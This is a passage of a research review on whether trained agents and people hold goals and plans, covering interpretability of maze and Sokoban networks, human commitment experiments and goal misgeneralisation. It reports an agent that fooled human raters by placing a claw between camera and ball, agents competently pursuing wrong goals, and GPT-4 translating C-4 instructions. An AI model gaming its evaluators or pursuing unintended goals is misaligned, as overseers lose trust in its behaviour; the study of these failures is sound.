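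The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works as a rough map of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 with ones from another maze and checked which action the network preferred at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the preferred action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they also carry a little other information.

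The researchers could also steer the network by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent would often head for the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. They measured the probability of the agent walking straight to the chosen square and converted it to an average per step, which was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.647 per step, the agent has only about a 1.3% chance of completing a ten-step path without deviating. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

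In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector set how strongly the network was drawn to cheese, adding it should also have made the agent more likely to go for the cheese. A simpler explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network, while adding it signals cheese that the network has already detected. This fits the researchers' finding that subtraction was often equivalent to the network not perceiving cheese there.

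The 11 channels encode where the cheese is, not whether the agent is currently going there. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes to find out what determines whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted its destination with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance, so cheese just behind a wall attracts the agent even if the way round is long.

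The network therefore had a usable representation of a goal but no single stable aim, and it could not keep one because it computes each action from the current image alone. An agent heading for the corner may come close to the cheese and turn towards it, without having reached the corner or found the way blocked. Neither destination would count as a persistent goal under Cohen and Levesque's definition.

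### An agent with no readable goal

A preliminary investigation of a different agent found no usable goal representation. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where it must gather resources, make tools and survive monster attacks. A researcher trained a network of about 5 million weights on the game for a billion steps, then trained linear probes to predict which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were the baseline probes, since a player's surroundings and inventory usually make it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

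The probing result is weak evidence that the network lacks an internal representation of its goal. When the observation reveals the goal, networks with and without such a representation would both produce this result. The failed edits are stronger evidence, but they only rule out steering by the particular goals and directions tested.

The researcher had more success by training copies of the agent further on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanting the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task.

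The transplanted weight values came from training on the new goal, so the experiment shows how small a change is needed to redirect the agent. It does not establish whether the original agent stored a goal in those weights. Different goals also involved different weights, and there was no common set of weights where one could write an arbitrary goal. The researcher interprets the result as evidence of a collection of reflexes, each tied to one kind of task, and found no sign of long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal.

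### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

The best evidence for something like an intention comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free network, the DRC, that plays Sokoban very well. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each action, and carries its activations over to the next step. It solves more puzzles when given extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

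In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The researchers guessed that the network would store a plan square by square, so they trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen.

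The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers labelled each episode's steps after it ended. A probe that received only the 32 activations for a single square did far better than one that received the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, which indicates that the network stores the plan for each square in that square's activations. The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

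To test whether the plan guides behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rate on 200 levels of each type, with randomly chosen edits of similar size as the control.

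| Route edited | Layer | Probe's weights (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets of weights. The most convincing comparison for boxes is therefore in the third layer, where the gap is largest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour, so the edit seems to have given the network a different plan rather than just pushing it in a different direction.

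### Readable plans that do little

These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult standard puzzles. Their more precise edit made the smallest change to the activations that raised the chosen answer's score to a set level. They counted how often this edit changed the agent's action as intended.

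| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1, %) | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

F1 measures accuracy, penalising both false alarms and missed cases. The best-case column is generous, because an edit counts as a success there if it works for any alternative direction that doesn't obviously ruin the puzzle. Even so, a plan that can be read from the network may have little effect on the agent's actions. The probe for the next box was more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing with it changed the agent's action only about one time in eighteen.

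*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), explains part of the discrepancy. The earlier probes had drawn partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Of the 96 channels in the network's three layers, the study found that 59 hold the plan directly. For example, in a channel for "right", a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Editing the box and agent channels directly changed the action as intended 88.1% of the time, and editing the channels that pass on the next action worked 99.7% of the time.

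### How the network settles on a plan

The researchers also used individual channels to trace how the network builds a plan. It starts with short path segments next to the boxes and the targets, then extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. If a path runs into an obstacle, the negative value spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative.

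When two routes are equally good, such as "down, then right" and "right, then down", both appear in the network at first. The channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the route that starts slightly stronger soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. This is a small mechanical counterpart to one function Bratman gave intentions, which is to settle on one option when desires and beliefs leave a tie.

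The network can also store a decision for later. When two boxes need to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is complete, and then a short-term channel takes it over. The two moves don't interfere with each other because the suppression acts only among short-term channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on this memory by erasing what the plan channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels by 41.3%. The network evidently can't rebuild a good plan from scratch at every step.

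The plan's strength does not correspond to the reward the network received in training. Each step reduced that reward by 0.1, but the activations do not encode the plan's length. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. The stored plan contains no preference for short routes, although the agent behaves as if it had one.

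### Keeping a plan and revising it

The network can revise its first plan. Bush and colleagues show cases of it dropping a direct route that turns out to be blocked, or reassigning a box to a different target. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan came to match its later behaviour more closely.

The agent also takes extra time for such revision on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in a small circle without touching any boxes, even though every step reduces its reward. It mostly does this at the start of a puzzle, when its plan is poor. The F1 score of the decoded plan was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments elsewhere, and it improved faster during the circles. Giving the agent six extra thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. In versions of the network that were penalized less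 for standing still than for moving, the agent replaced many of the circles with standing still.

This makes goal persistence harder to measure from behavior alone. When the agent walks away from a box and comes back, it often seems to be working out how to reach the goal it already has, but someone counting reversals would record this as wavering.

Revision also limits how long a plan imposed by researchers will last. When two plans were equally good, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent follow either one. If they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better one and followed that. A sensible planner should do this, and it would mean that the network doesn't favor a plan merely because it is the current one. But the researchers note that they had edited only one square, so the rest of the network may still have contained the original plan.

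### Other networks and later work

Most of this evidence comes from one architecture and one game. The main mechanisms did reappear in four other training runs of the DRC, and Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a version of Pac-Man. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes planning-like behaviour in model-free agents on a more open-ended task, foraging in a simulated world with predators.

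Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained new Sokoban agents with and without the ability to carry activations from one step to the next. With roughly the same computation per step, the agents that carried activations earned higher returns at every compute budget tested. The whole board is visible, so the agents do not need memory to know where things are, and the advantage probably comes from continuing earlier computation. The same square-by-square probes support this explanation. A four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps and performed almost as well. Carried activations let an agent both keep a plan and improve it, so comparing agents with and without them cannot separate the benefit of commitment from that of more time to think.

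In October 2026, Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* tested whether teams of AI research agents could rediscover Bush and colleagues' findings. The teams received a trained Sokoban agent and the research question, but not the original paper or web access. On average they recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did best at finding readable plans and worse at showing how the network constructs them or at changing its behaviour, and they never discovered that it searches from both ends. This is not quite an independent replication, since Chung worked on the original study and the paper was public early enough that the AI models may have seen it in training. Recall alone can't explain the score, though, because other systems built on some of the same models recovered less than 20%.

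### Plans and later choices

Probes and interventions can show that a network encodes a goal or plan and that the agent's actions depend on it. But most of these experiments measure whether editing this encoding changes one action or whether the agent still solves the puzzle, not whether its choices are consistent across many decisions.

The Sokoban probes come closest to measuring dynamic consistency, almost by accident. The researchers label each square by what the agent later does, so an accurate probe means that the agent's current plan agrees with its later choices. Taufeeque and colleagues found high agreement, predicting box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. But a difficult Sokoban puzzle has few solutions, so any agent that reliably solves it will make much the same moves whether it settles on them in advance or works them out afresh at each step. Showing that the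 stored plan makes the agent more consistent would require a comparison with an agent that performs equally well without one. Erasing the plan doesn't provide that comparison, because it ruins performance.

Puzzles with two equally good solutions would avoid this problem, since an agent can solve them even if it switches routes partway. An investigator could remove the connections that let one route suppress the other, run the altered and original networks on such puzzles, and count how often each switches routes in the attempts that both complete. The path-channel study removed these connections and showed that both plans stay active, but it reports the effect on the network's activations rather than on the agent's route.

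Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared an agent's choices with its internal state. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a grid drawn in text and told it to move to a goal square. They decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and calculated which moves would be best if that map were accurate. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were among the best moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

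The evidence is weaker than these percentages make it appear. About 87% of the agent's moves fitted the real grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded one, so the decoded map is not the best available explanation of its choices. Some mistakes would also match the decoded map by chance, because two of the four directions in an open grid are often equally good. On one size of grid, a linear probe recovered only 39.1% of squares while a more complex probe recovered 75.7%, which raises the old concern that the probe itself may have supplied part of the map. When Arghal and colleagues edited single layers at the points where they had read the map, the agent's actions did not change. Its actions changed only when they edited all layers at once, at other points in the text.

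Some grids contained a key but no door to open. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

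## Comparisons with people who commit to a goal

Psychologists have studied the effects of commitment in people. They set tasks that an agent can solve without committing to a goal, then looked for choices people made that such an agent would not.

### Two equally good restaurants

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked people to steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The restaurants were equally desirable and equally far away, ten steps on average. The instructions warned that each step carried a 10% chance of a random drift into a neighbouring square, but never mentioned intentions or commitment.

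In the first nine trials, the drifts were random. In the tenth, the program waited until the player first tried to move towards one restaurant and away from the other, then moved the figure one square the opposite way instead. Suppose both restaurants are seven steps away when the player presses "right". The player expects to end up six steps from the right-hand restaurant and eight from the left-hand one, but the drift reverses these distances. Continuing to the right-hand restaurant now takes two more steps than switching to the left-hand one.

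Of 50 participants, 35 (70%) carried on toward the farther restaurant, although they earned a bonus for efficiency. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues ran a computer agent based on a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. At every step, this agent chooses by the expected reward from its current square, with a little randomness, and keeps no record of where it was heading. It switched to the nearer restaurant in all 50 simulations.

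Cheng, Zhu and colleagues later repeated the experiment in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, and 28 of 50 people (56%) carried on. The difference from the earlier 35 of 50 could be chance, and across both groups 63% carried on. In another version from the 2023 paper, the drift left the two restaurants equally far away, and 19 of 20 people kept to their original destination, compared with 11 of 20 simulated agents.

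### Four signs of intention

*Intention beyond Desire* (2021) lists resistance to disruption as one of four signs of intention. People in its experiments also avoided paths that would tempt them to replan, formed commitments gradually, and planned their next goal before finishing the current one, none of which the recomputing agent did.

To test whether people avoid temptation, Cheng and colleagues placed barriers on the map so that players came to a crossroads with two equally short paths. One path led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. An agent that only maximizes expected reward should be indifferent between them. Twenty people played 240 such maps each in the laboratory, and 31 played a shorter version online. As a control, another 30 people played maps with the same barriers but with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths stayed open. The table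 shows how often players chose the path to a single restaurant, or the same path in the control maps, as a percentage of choices.

| Steps before the crossroads | Laboratory | Online | Online control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 34 | 45 |
| 1 | 44 | – | – |
| 2 | 65 | – | – |
| 4 | 86 | 64 | 48 |
| 6 | 80 | – | – |

After a few steps, people tended to take the path that closed off one of the two restaurants. At the very start, they tended to keep both available, and this tendency was clear in the online group. The control group showed no reliable preference, so the shape of the barriers does not explain the result.

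The rise with the number of steps is the evidence that commitment forms gradually. The drift experiment fits this too, since each additional step a player took before revealing a destination raised the odds of sticking with it by 22%. Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra steps as time to deliberate.

For the last sign, 20 people played a game similar to Pac-Man, with two dots on the screen at any time. When a player ate one dot, a new one appeared elsewhere and the other stayed where it was. If the old and new dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57% of the time. When one dot was five steps further away than the other, they chose the further one in 17% of trials if it was old and 4% if it was new. They also set off towards old dots about 50 milliseconds sooner than towards new ones.

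This is the weakest of the four results. The old dot had been on the screen longer, and players may have needed a moment to notice the new one. That delay could explain the faster start and some of the preference, even if players had no advance plan.

### Building an agent that commits

The recomputing agent carries nothing over from earlier steps, so it had almost no way to resist the drift. Its failure shows that people carry something over, but not what they carry over. Comparing people with an agent that commits to a goal would be more informative.

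Cheng and colleagues discuss the simplest version of such an agent, which picks a restaurant at random and heads for it until it arrives. They did not run it, but they argue that it would resist the drift to some extent and would not reproduce people's choices at the crossroads. Both paths lead to its chosen restaurant equally fast, so it would not favor the one that rules out the other restaurant. It would also never switch restaurants after a drift, whereas 37 of the 100 people in the two groups did.

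They also propose a more elaborate model, in which a person starts moving without a clear intention and infers one from her own actions. Suppose she starts out considering both restaurants equally likely, and pressing "right" is twice as likely if she is heading for the right-hand one. After pressing it once, she puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favor of that restaurant. If she then aims for each restaurant with the probability she has inferred, she heads right with probability 2/3, and another step right raises the odds further. A drift is not one of her own actions, so in this simple version it leaves the odds unchanged. According to Cheng and colleagues, a 2022 study implemented this kind of model for the crossroads choices, but the 2023 paper gives no figures for how closely it matched people.

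### Holding on for too long

Persisting with a goal can waste more than two steps. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, asked 30 people to fill as many nets as they could with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind at a time, so anyone who switched lost what they had collected. Suppose a net needs 20 units and holds 12 crabs, and the supply of crabs falls to one per turn while octopus is available at five per turn. The player should switch to octopus, because filling the net from empty would take four turns, while finishing with crabs would take eight.

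One model samples possible future offers and chooses whatever is likely to fill a net soonest. It predicted people's choices better than any simpler model tested, but people abandoned their goals less readily than the model did, especially when a net was nearly full.

Attention seems to be part of the reason people over-persisted. As the net filled up, they became less sensitive to both the current goal's value and the alternatives, but their sensitivity to the alternatives fell more. In a separate memory test, they were better at recalling the location of the symbol for their current goal, and people with a larger recall advantage over-persisted more (a correlation of 0.50).

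Holton and colleagues then tested 23 patients with brain damage. Four had damage to a part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the front of the brain) where activity in healthy people had tracked progress towards the goal. These four over-persisted less than the other patients and healthy people of similar age did. An overlapping group of five filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as the healthy group. The groups are very small, but the results suggest that a person can lose some of the bias towards persistence and still make good choices about when to switch.

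### When momentum is a good guide

In the fishing task, people may have persisted because they didn't want to lose a half-full net. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) reduced this motive by letting people keep their progress when they switched goals. Players collected tokens in three suits (cats, hats and cars) and earned points only when they completed a suit, which took seven tokens. The chances of getting each kind of token changed every 30 rounds.

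Suppose a player has five cats and two hats, and the new chances are 20% for a cat and 80% for a hat. Finishing the cats would take 2/0.2 = 10 rounds on average, and finishing the hats would take 5/0.8 = 6.25, so she should switch. If the chances are instead 40% and 60%, the cats would take 5 rounds and the hats 8.3, so she should stay. Persistence is sometimes the best choice, so the researchers counted it as a bias only when an agent that looked ahead in this way would have switched.

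In the first two experiments, with 44 and 49 participants, people favoured the suit with the most progress over the one the forward-looking agent would choose. They often returned to that suit after leaving it, so a reluctance to switch doesn't fully explain the bias. Telling another 67 people the probabilities in each block, though not which suit had the best chance, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

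Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a quantity they call momentum. A player values a goal at

Q = vm + b,

where m is the fraction already completed, v is a learned estimate of how fast it is progressing, and b is a separate bias for that goal. After each round, the player compares the new value with the old one, δ = γQ_new − Q_old, then adds αδm to v and αδ to b, where α is the learning rate.

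The model adjusts slowly to setbacks. With v = 0.5, b = 0.1 and five of seven tokens, the goal's value is 0.457. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.4, the value falls by 3%, to 0.443, if the next card yields no token. A forward-looking agent with the same learning rate would lower its estimate of the chance of a token by 40%, for example from 0.8 to 0.48.

Momentum predicted people's choices better than the alternatives tested, all of which also included a penalty for switching and a tendency to repeat recent choices. In the first two experiments, however, the forward-looking model also reproduced the main patterns, so the evidence for momentum was less decisive. A fourth experiment distinguished the two models better because the suits required different numbers of tokens (four, six or eight). When fitted to people's choices, the forward-looking model favoured the suit that required the fewest tokens,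 but people did not.

In simulations where the chances changed gradually, an agent using momentum needed simpler calculations than the forward-looking agent and collected almost as many suits, because recent progress predicted the near future well. When the chances reversed abruptly, the momentum agent fell behind because past progress kept the old goal's value high after its chances had dropped sharply.

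### Can re-evaluation replace intention?

Bratman held that intentions settle ties, save deliberation and coordinate what a person does over time. One could reply that a reinforcement learning agent can do all this by re-evaluating its options at every step. Suppose the corridor robot is on square 3, midway between the door and the charger. Heading for either is worth 0.9, so it picks a direction at random. After one step right, heading for the charger is worth 1 and heading for the door 0.81, so the robot carries on to the charger without storing any decision. Choosing takes little computation, because training has already computed the values. Those values also take the robot's later choices into account, so if they are accurate, its present choice fits its future ones.

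The navigation experiments support much of this reply. In the first nine trials of the original experiment, the recomputing agent went on to reach the restaurant it had first turned towards in 92% of cases, compared with 96% for people, so an observer would usually have thought the agent was committed.

Re-evaluating and committing to a goal lead to different choices after the deliberate drift. When both restaurants are seven steps away, each is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.53. After the drift, the original destination is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48 and the other 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the agent switches and saves two steps. Re-evaluating is the better strategy for this task, since the people who persisted gained nothing that the task rewarded.

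To account for what people do, the model needs an addition, most obviously a penalty for changing destination. If the penalty is equivalent to one step, the agent will persist when the drift leaves both destinations equally far away, but switch when persisting takes two extra steps. If the penalty is equivalent to three steps, it will persist in both cases. Differences in the penalty between people could explain why 95% persisted when the distances were equal and only 63% did when persisting took two extra steps.

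To apply this charge, however, the agent must remember which destination it chose. It then has a stored goal that it keeps until an alternative is better by some margin. Such a goal plays much of the role that Bratman gave to intention, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it.

Momentum cannot replace the charge here. If the player started ten steps from both restaurants, the drift leaves her 20% of the way to the one she chose and 40% of the way to the other. Unless she has learned different speeds for the two, momentum favours switching.

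It is also unclear what the charge represents. It may be mental effort, though planning a new route across an open grid takes very little. In their later study, Cheng and colleagues kept the maps the same and changed only the company, with 50 people in each condition. Of the people who played alone, 56% persisted, compared with 86% when someone sat in the room reading a book, 88% when they played alongside a computer agent they believed was a person, and 92% alongside an actual person. Someone reading nearby doesn't make a route harder to plan, so mental effort is unlikely to explain that increase. The results fit the researchers' suggestion that commitment has social roots and serves partly to make people predictable to one another.

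A defender of re-evaluation could add a reward for appearing steadfast, but a theory that adds a new reward for each thing people do ends up ruling nothing out, which was also the problem with unrestricted utility functions. The crossroads are a further problem for re-evaluation, because the effort of keeping two restaurants in mind could explain why people close off one option after four steps, but not why they prefer to keep both open at the start.

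### From people to trained agents

These studies show that commitment changes what people do, and that it often makes them do worse in tasks where circumstances suddenly change. None of the studies added a commitment to an artificial agent while keeping the rest of the agent the same, so they do not show that adding one to a trained network would have a similar effect. Human persistence depends on attention and on who else is present, but these factors may not affect a network with a learned switch for its subgoals, like the one Kobayashi and colleagues built.

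A trained network could benefit more from commitment than the people in these experiments did, because its value estimates contain errors. If two destinations are both 50 steps away, a step towards one raises its value only about 0.001 above the other's. A small error in the estimates could turn the agent round, and another could turn it back. A penalty for switching would prevent this, but it would also keep the agent pursuing a goal that really had become slightly worse.

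Researchers could measure this trade-off by introducing errors into the recomputing agent's values and running it on the same maps with different switching charges.

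## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Commitment helps an agent reach whatever goal it has, which is useful to the designer only if the designer intended that goal. The corridor robot pushes against the end wall after someone moves its charger because it cannot detect the move. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated a stranger failure, in which the agent runs past the object it was trained to reach even though its input shows that object.

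### How correct rewards teach the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot memorise a route. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

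At first the agent acts mostly at random. Sometimes it happens to move right and reaches the coin, and training makes the actions it took in those attempts more likely. Eventually it clears the obstacles and reaches the coin reliably. But "get the coin" and "go right" require the same behaviour in every training level and earn the same reward, so the reward can't distinguish between them. Which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals, or *proxies*, that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback.

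Langosco and colleagues tested the trained agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The intended objective was to get the coin, but the agent's behavioural objective was roughly to go right.

The success rate hides this because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The difference may come entirely from avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent had the coin in plain view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

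When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test.

### Collecting keys for their own sake

In CoinRun the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training. Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests task shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the match is looser. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key.

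The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half the keys. But it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, and it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

An agent can also cause the change in conditions itself. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields earned no reward, but they protected the agent and destroyed monsters that collided with it. Training attempts lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, now useless, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step attempts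 had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples.

Sometimes the training does not make clear which behaviour would be wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

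### Bad rewards and plain incompetence

A badly written reward causes a different failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses an agent that people rewarded for grasping a ball with a simulated claw. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because this looked like grasping. It scored well while doing something its designers did not want, whereas the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and scored badly on it under the new conditions.

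An agent can score badly because it is incompetent or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its images upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Its skill made its score worse than if it had stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

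Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still has the abilities that the intended task needs and its behaviour fits some other goal. They do not require the agent to have any internal representation of that goal.

Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of a set of possible goals with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that follows a fixed rule. In a small grid, they moved the goal and examined a path that led to its old position. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this path came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

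### One agent, two wrong goals

Establishing that the agent had learned to "go right" took further tests, because it might have been heading for the wall beside the coin. The learning algorithm trains a policy, or *actor*, together with a value function, or *critic*. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's values were highest near the end wall, and that the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time, even though the critic's estimate fell beyond the wall.

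The designer intended the agent to reach the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor simply moved right. This complicates Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that disappointment in the value function might reveal what an agent intends. Here the value function would have indicated the wall as the goal, although the policy was not directed at reaching it.

### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

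A more general test of intention is whether an agent would still act the same way if it were going to get the outcome anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

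In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. Roughly, it intended an outcome O if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed as π would have caused it],

where U is the agent's total reward. Suppose the corridor robot starts on square 3, each step costs 0.1 and reaching the charger on square 5 is worth 1. Walking there gives 0.8 and staying put gives 0. If the robot would be charged in any case, staying put gives 1, so it intended to charge. Suppose it also trips a lamp on square 4. If the lamp were guaranteed to light, staying put would still give 0, so lighting the lamp was a side effect. When several outcomes together provide the reason, the definition looks for the smallest set that satisfies the inequality.

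Because an investigator often does not know what an agent values or believes, Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of their definition, in which the investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally whatever the investigator changes, and changes its policy only when doing so gives a strictly higher return.

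They apply the behavioural version to two CoinRun agents. The agent trained only on coins at the right-hand end of the level continues to the end even when the coin is directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end once the coin is in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. By the same reasoning, the permeable wall shows that the first agent was not going right just to touch the wall.

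A negative result means little if the agent cannot detect the guarantee. The corridor robot whose only input is its square would behave the same way whatever an investigator guaranteed. A positive result can mislead too, because the intervention may change something else. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest that naming C-4 may instead have made the model recognise what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

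The test identifies the reason for a choice but does not establish an intention in Bratman's sense, which settles what an agent will do later. The paper explicitly distinguishes the two.

### Consistent preferences that nobody trained

CoinRun shows that an agent can pursue one wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated whether such agents have a whole set of consistent preferences, and whether the agents' training history predicts those preferences.

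Researchers trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. There were 12 objects, combining three colours and four shapes, and they trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of every agent further on each of eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 for every other step. The agents received only an image of the maze, with no goal input.

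In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that were new to the agents, and tested all 276 pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes per pair and counted how often it reached each object first. The agents in this analysis had trained with only one object in the maze, so their training had never required them to choose between two.

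If the preferences are consistent, one score per object should be enough to describe them. The probability that an agent picks A over B would then be

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

This formula cannot represent circular preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The test could have failed because they fixed the list of objects in advance, whereas a utility function that may depend on anything can be made to fit any behavior. The test measures whether the agent's preferences are consistent, not whether it turned back on its way to an object.

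Agents often preferred objects the designer had not asked for, and these tended to share a feature with the training goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. Training on one feature could also change how much an agent valued another.

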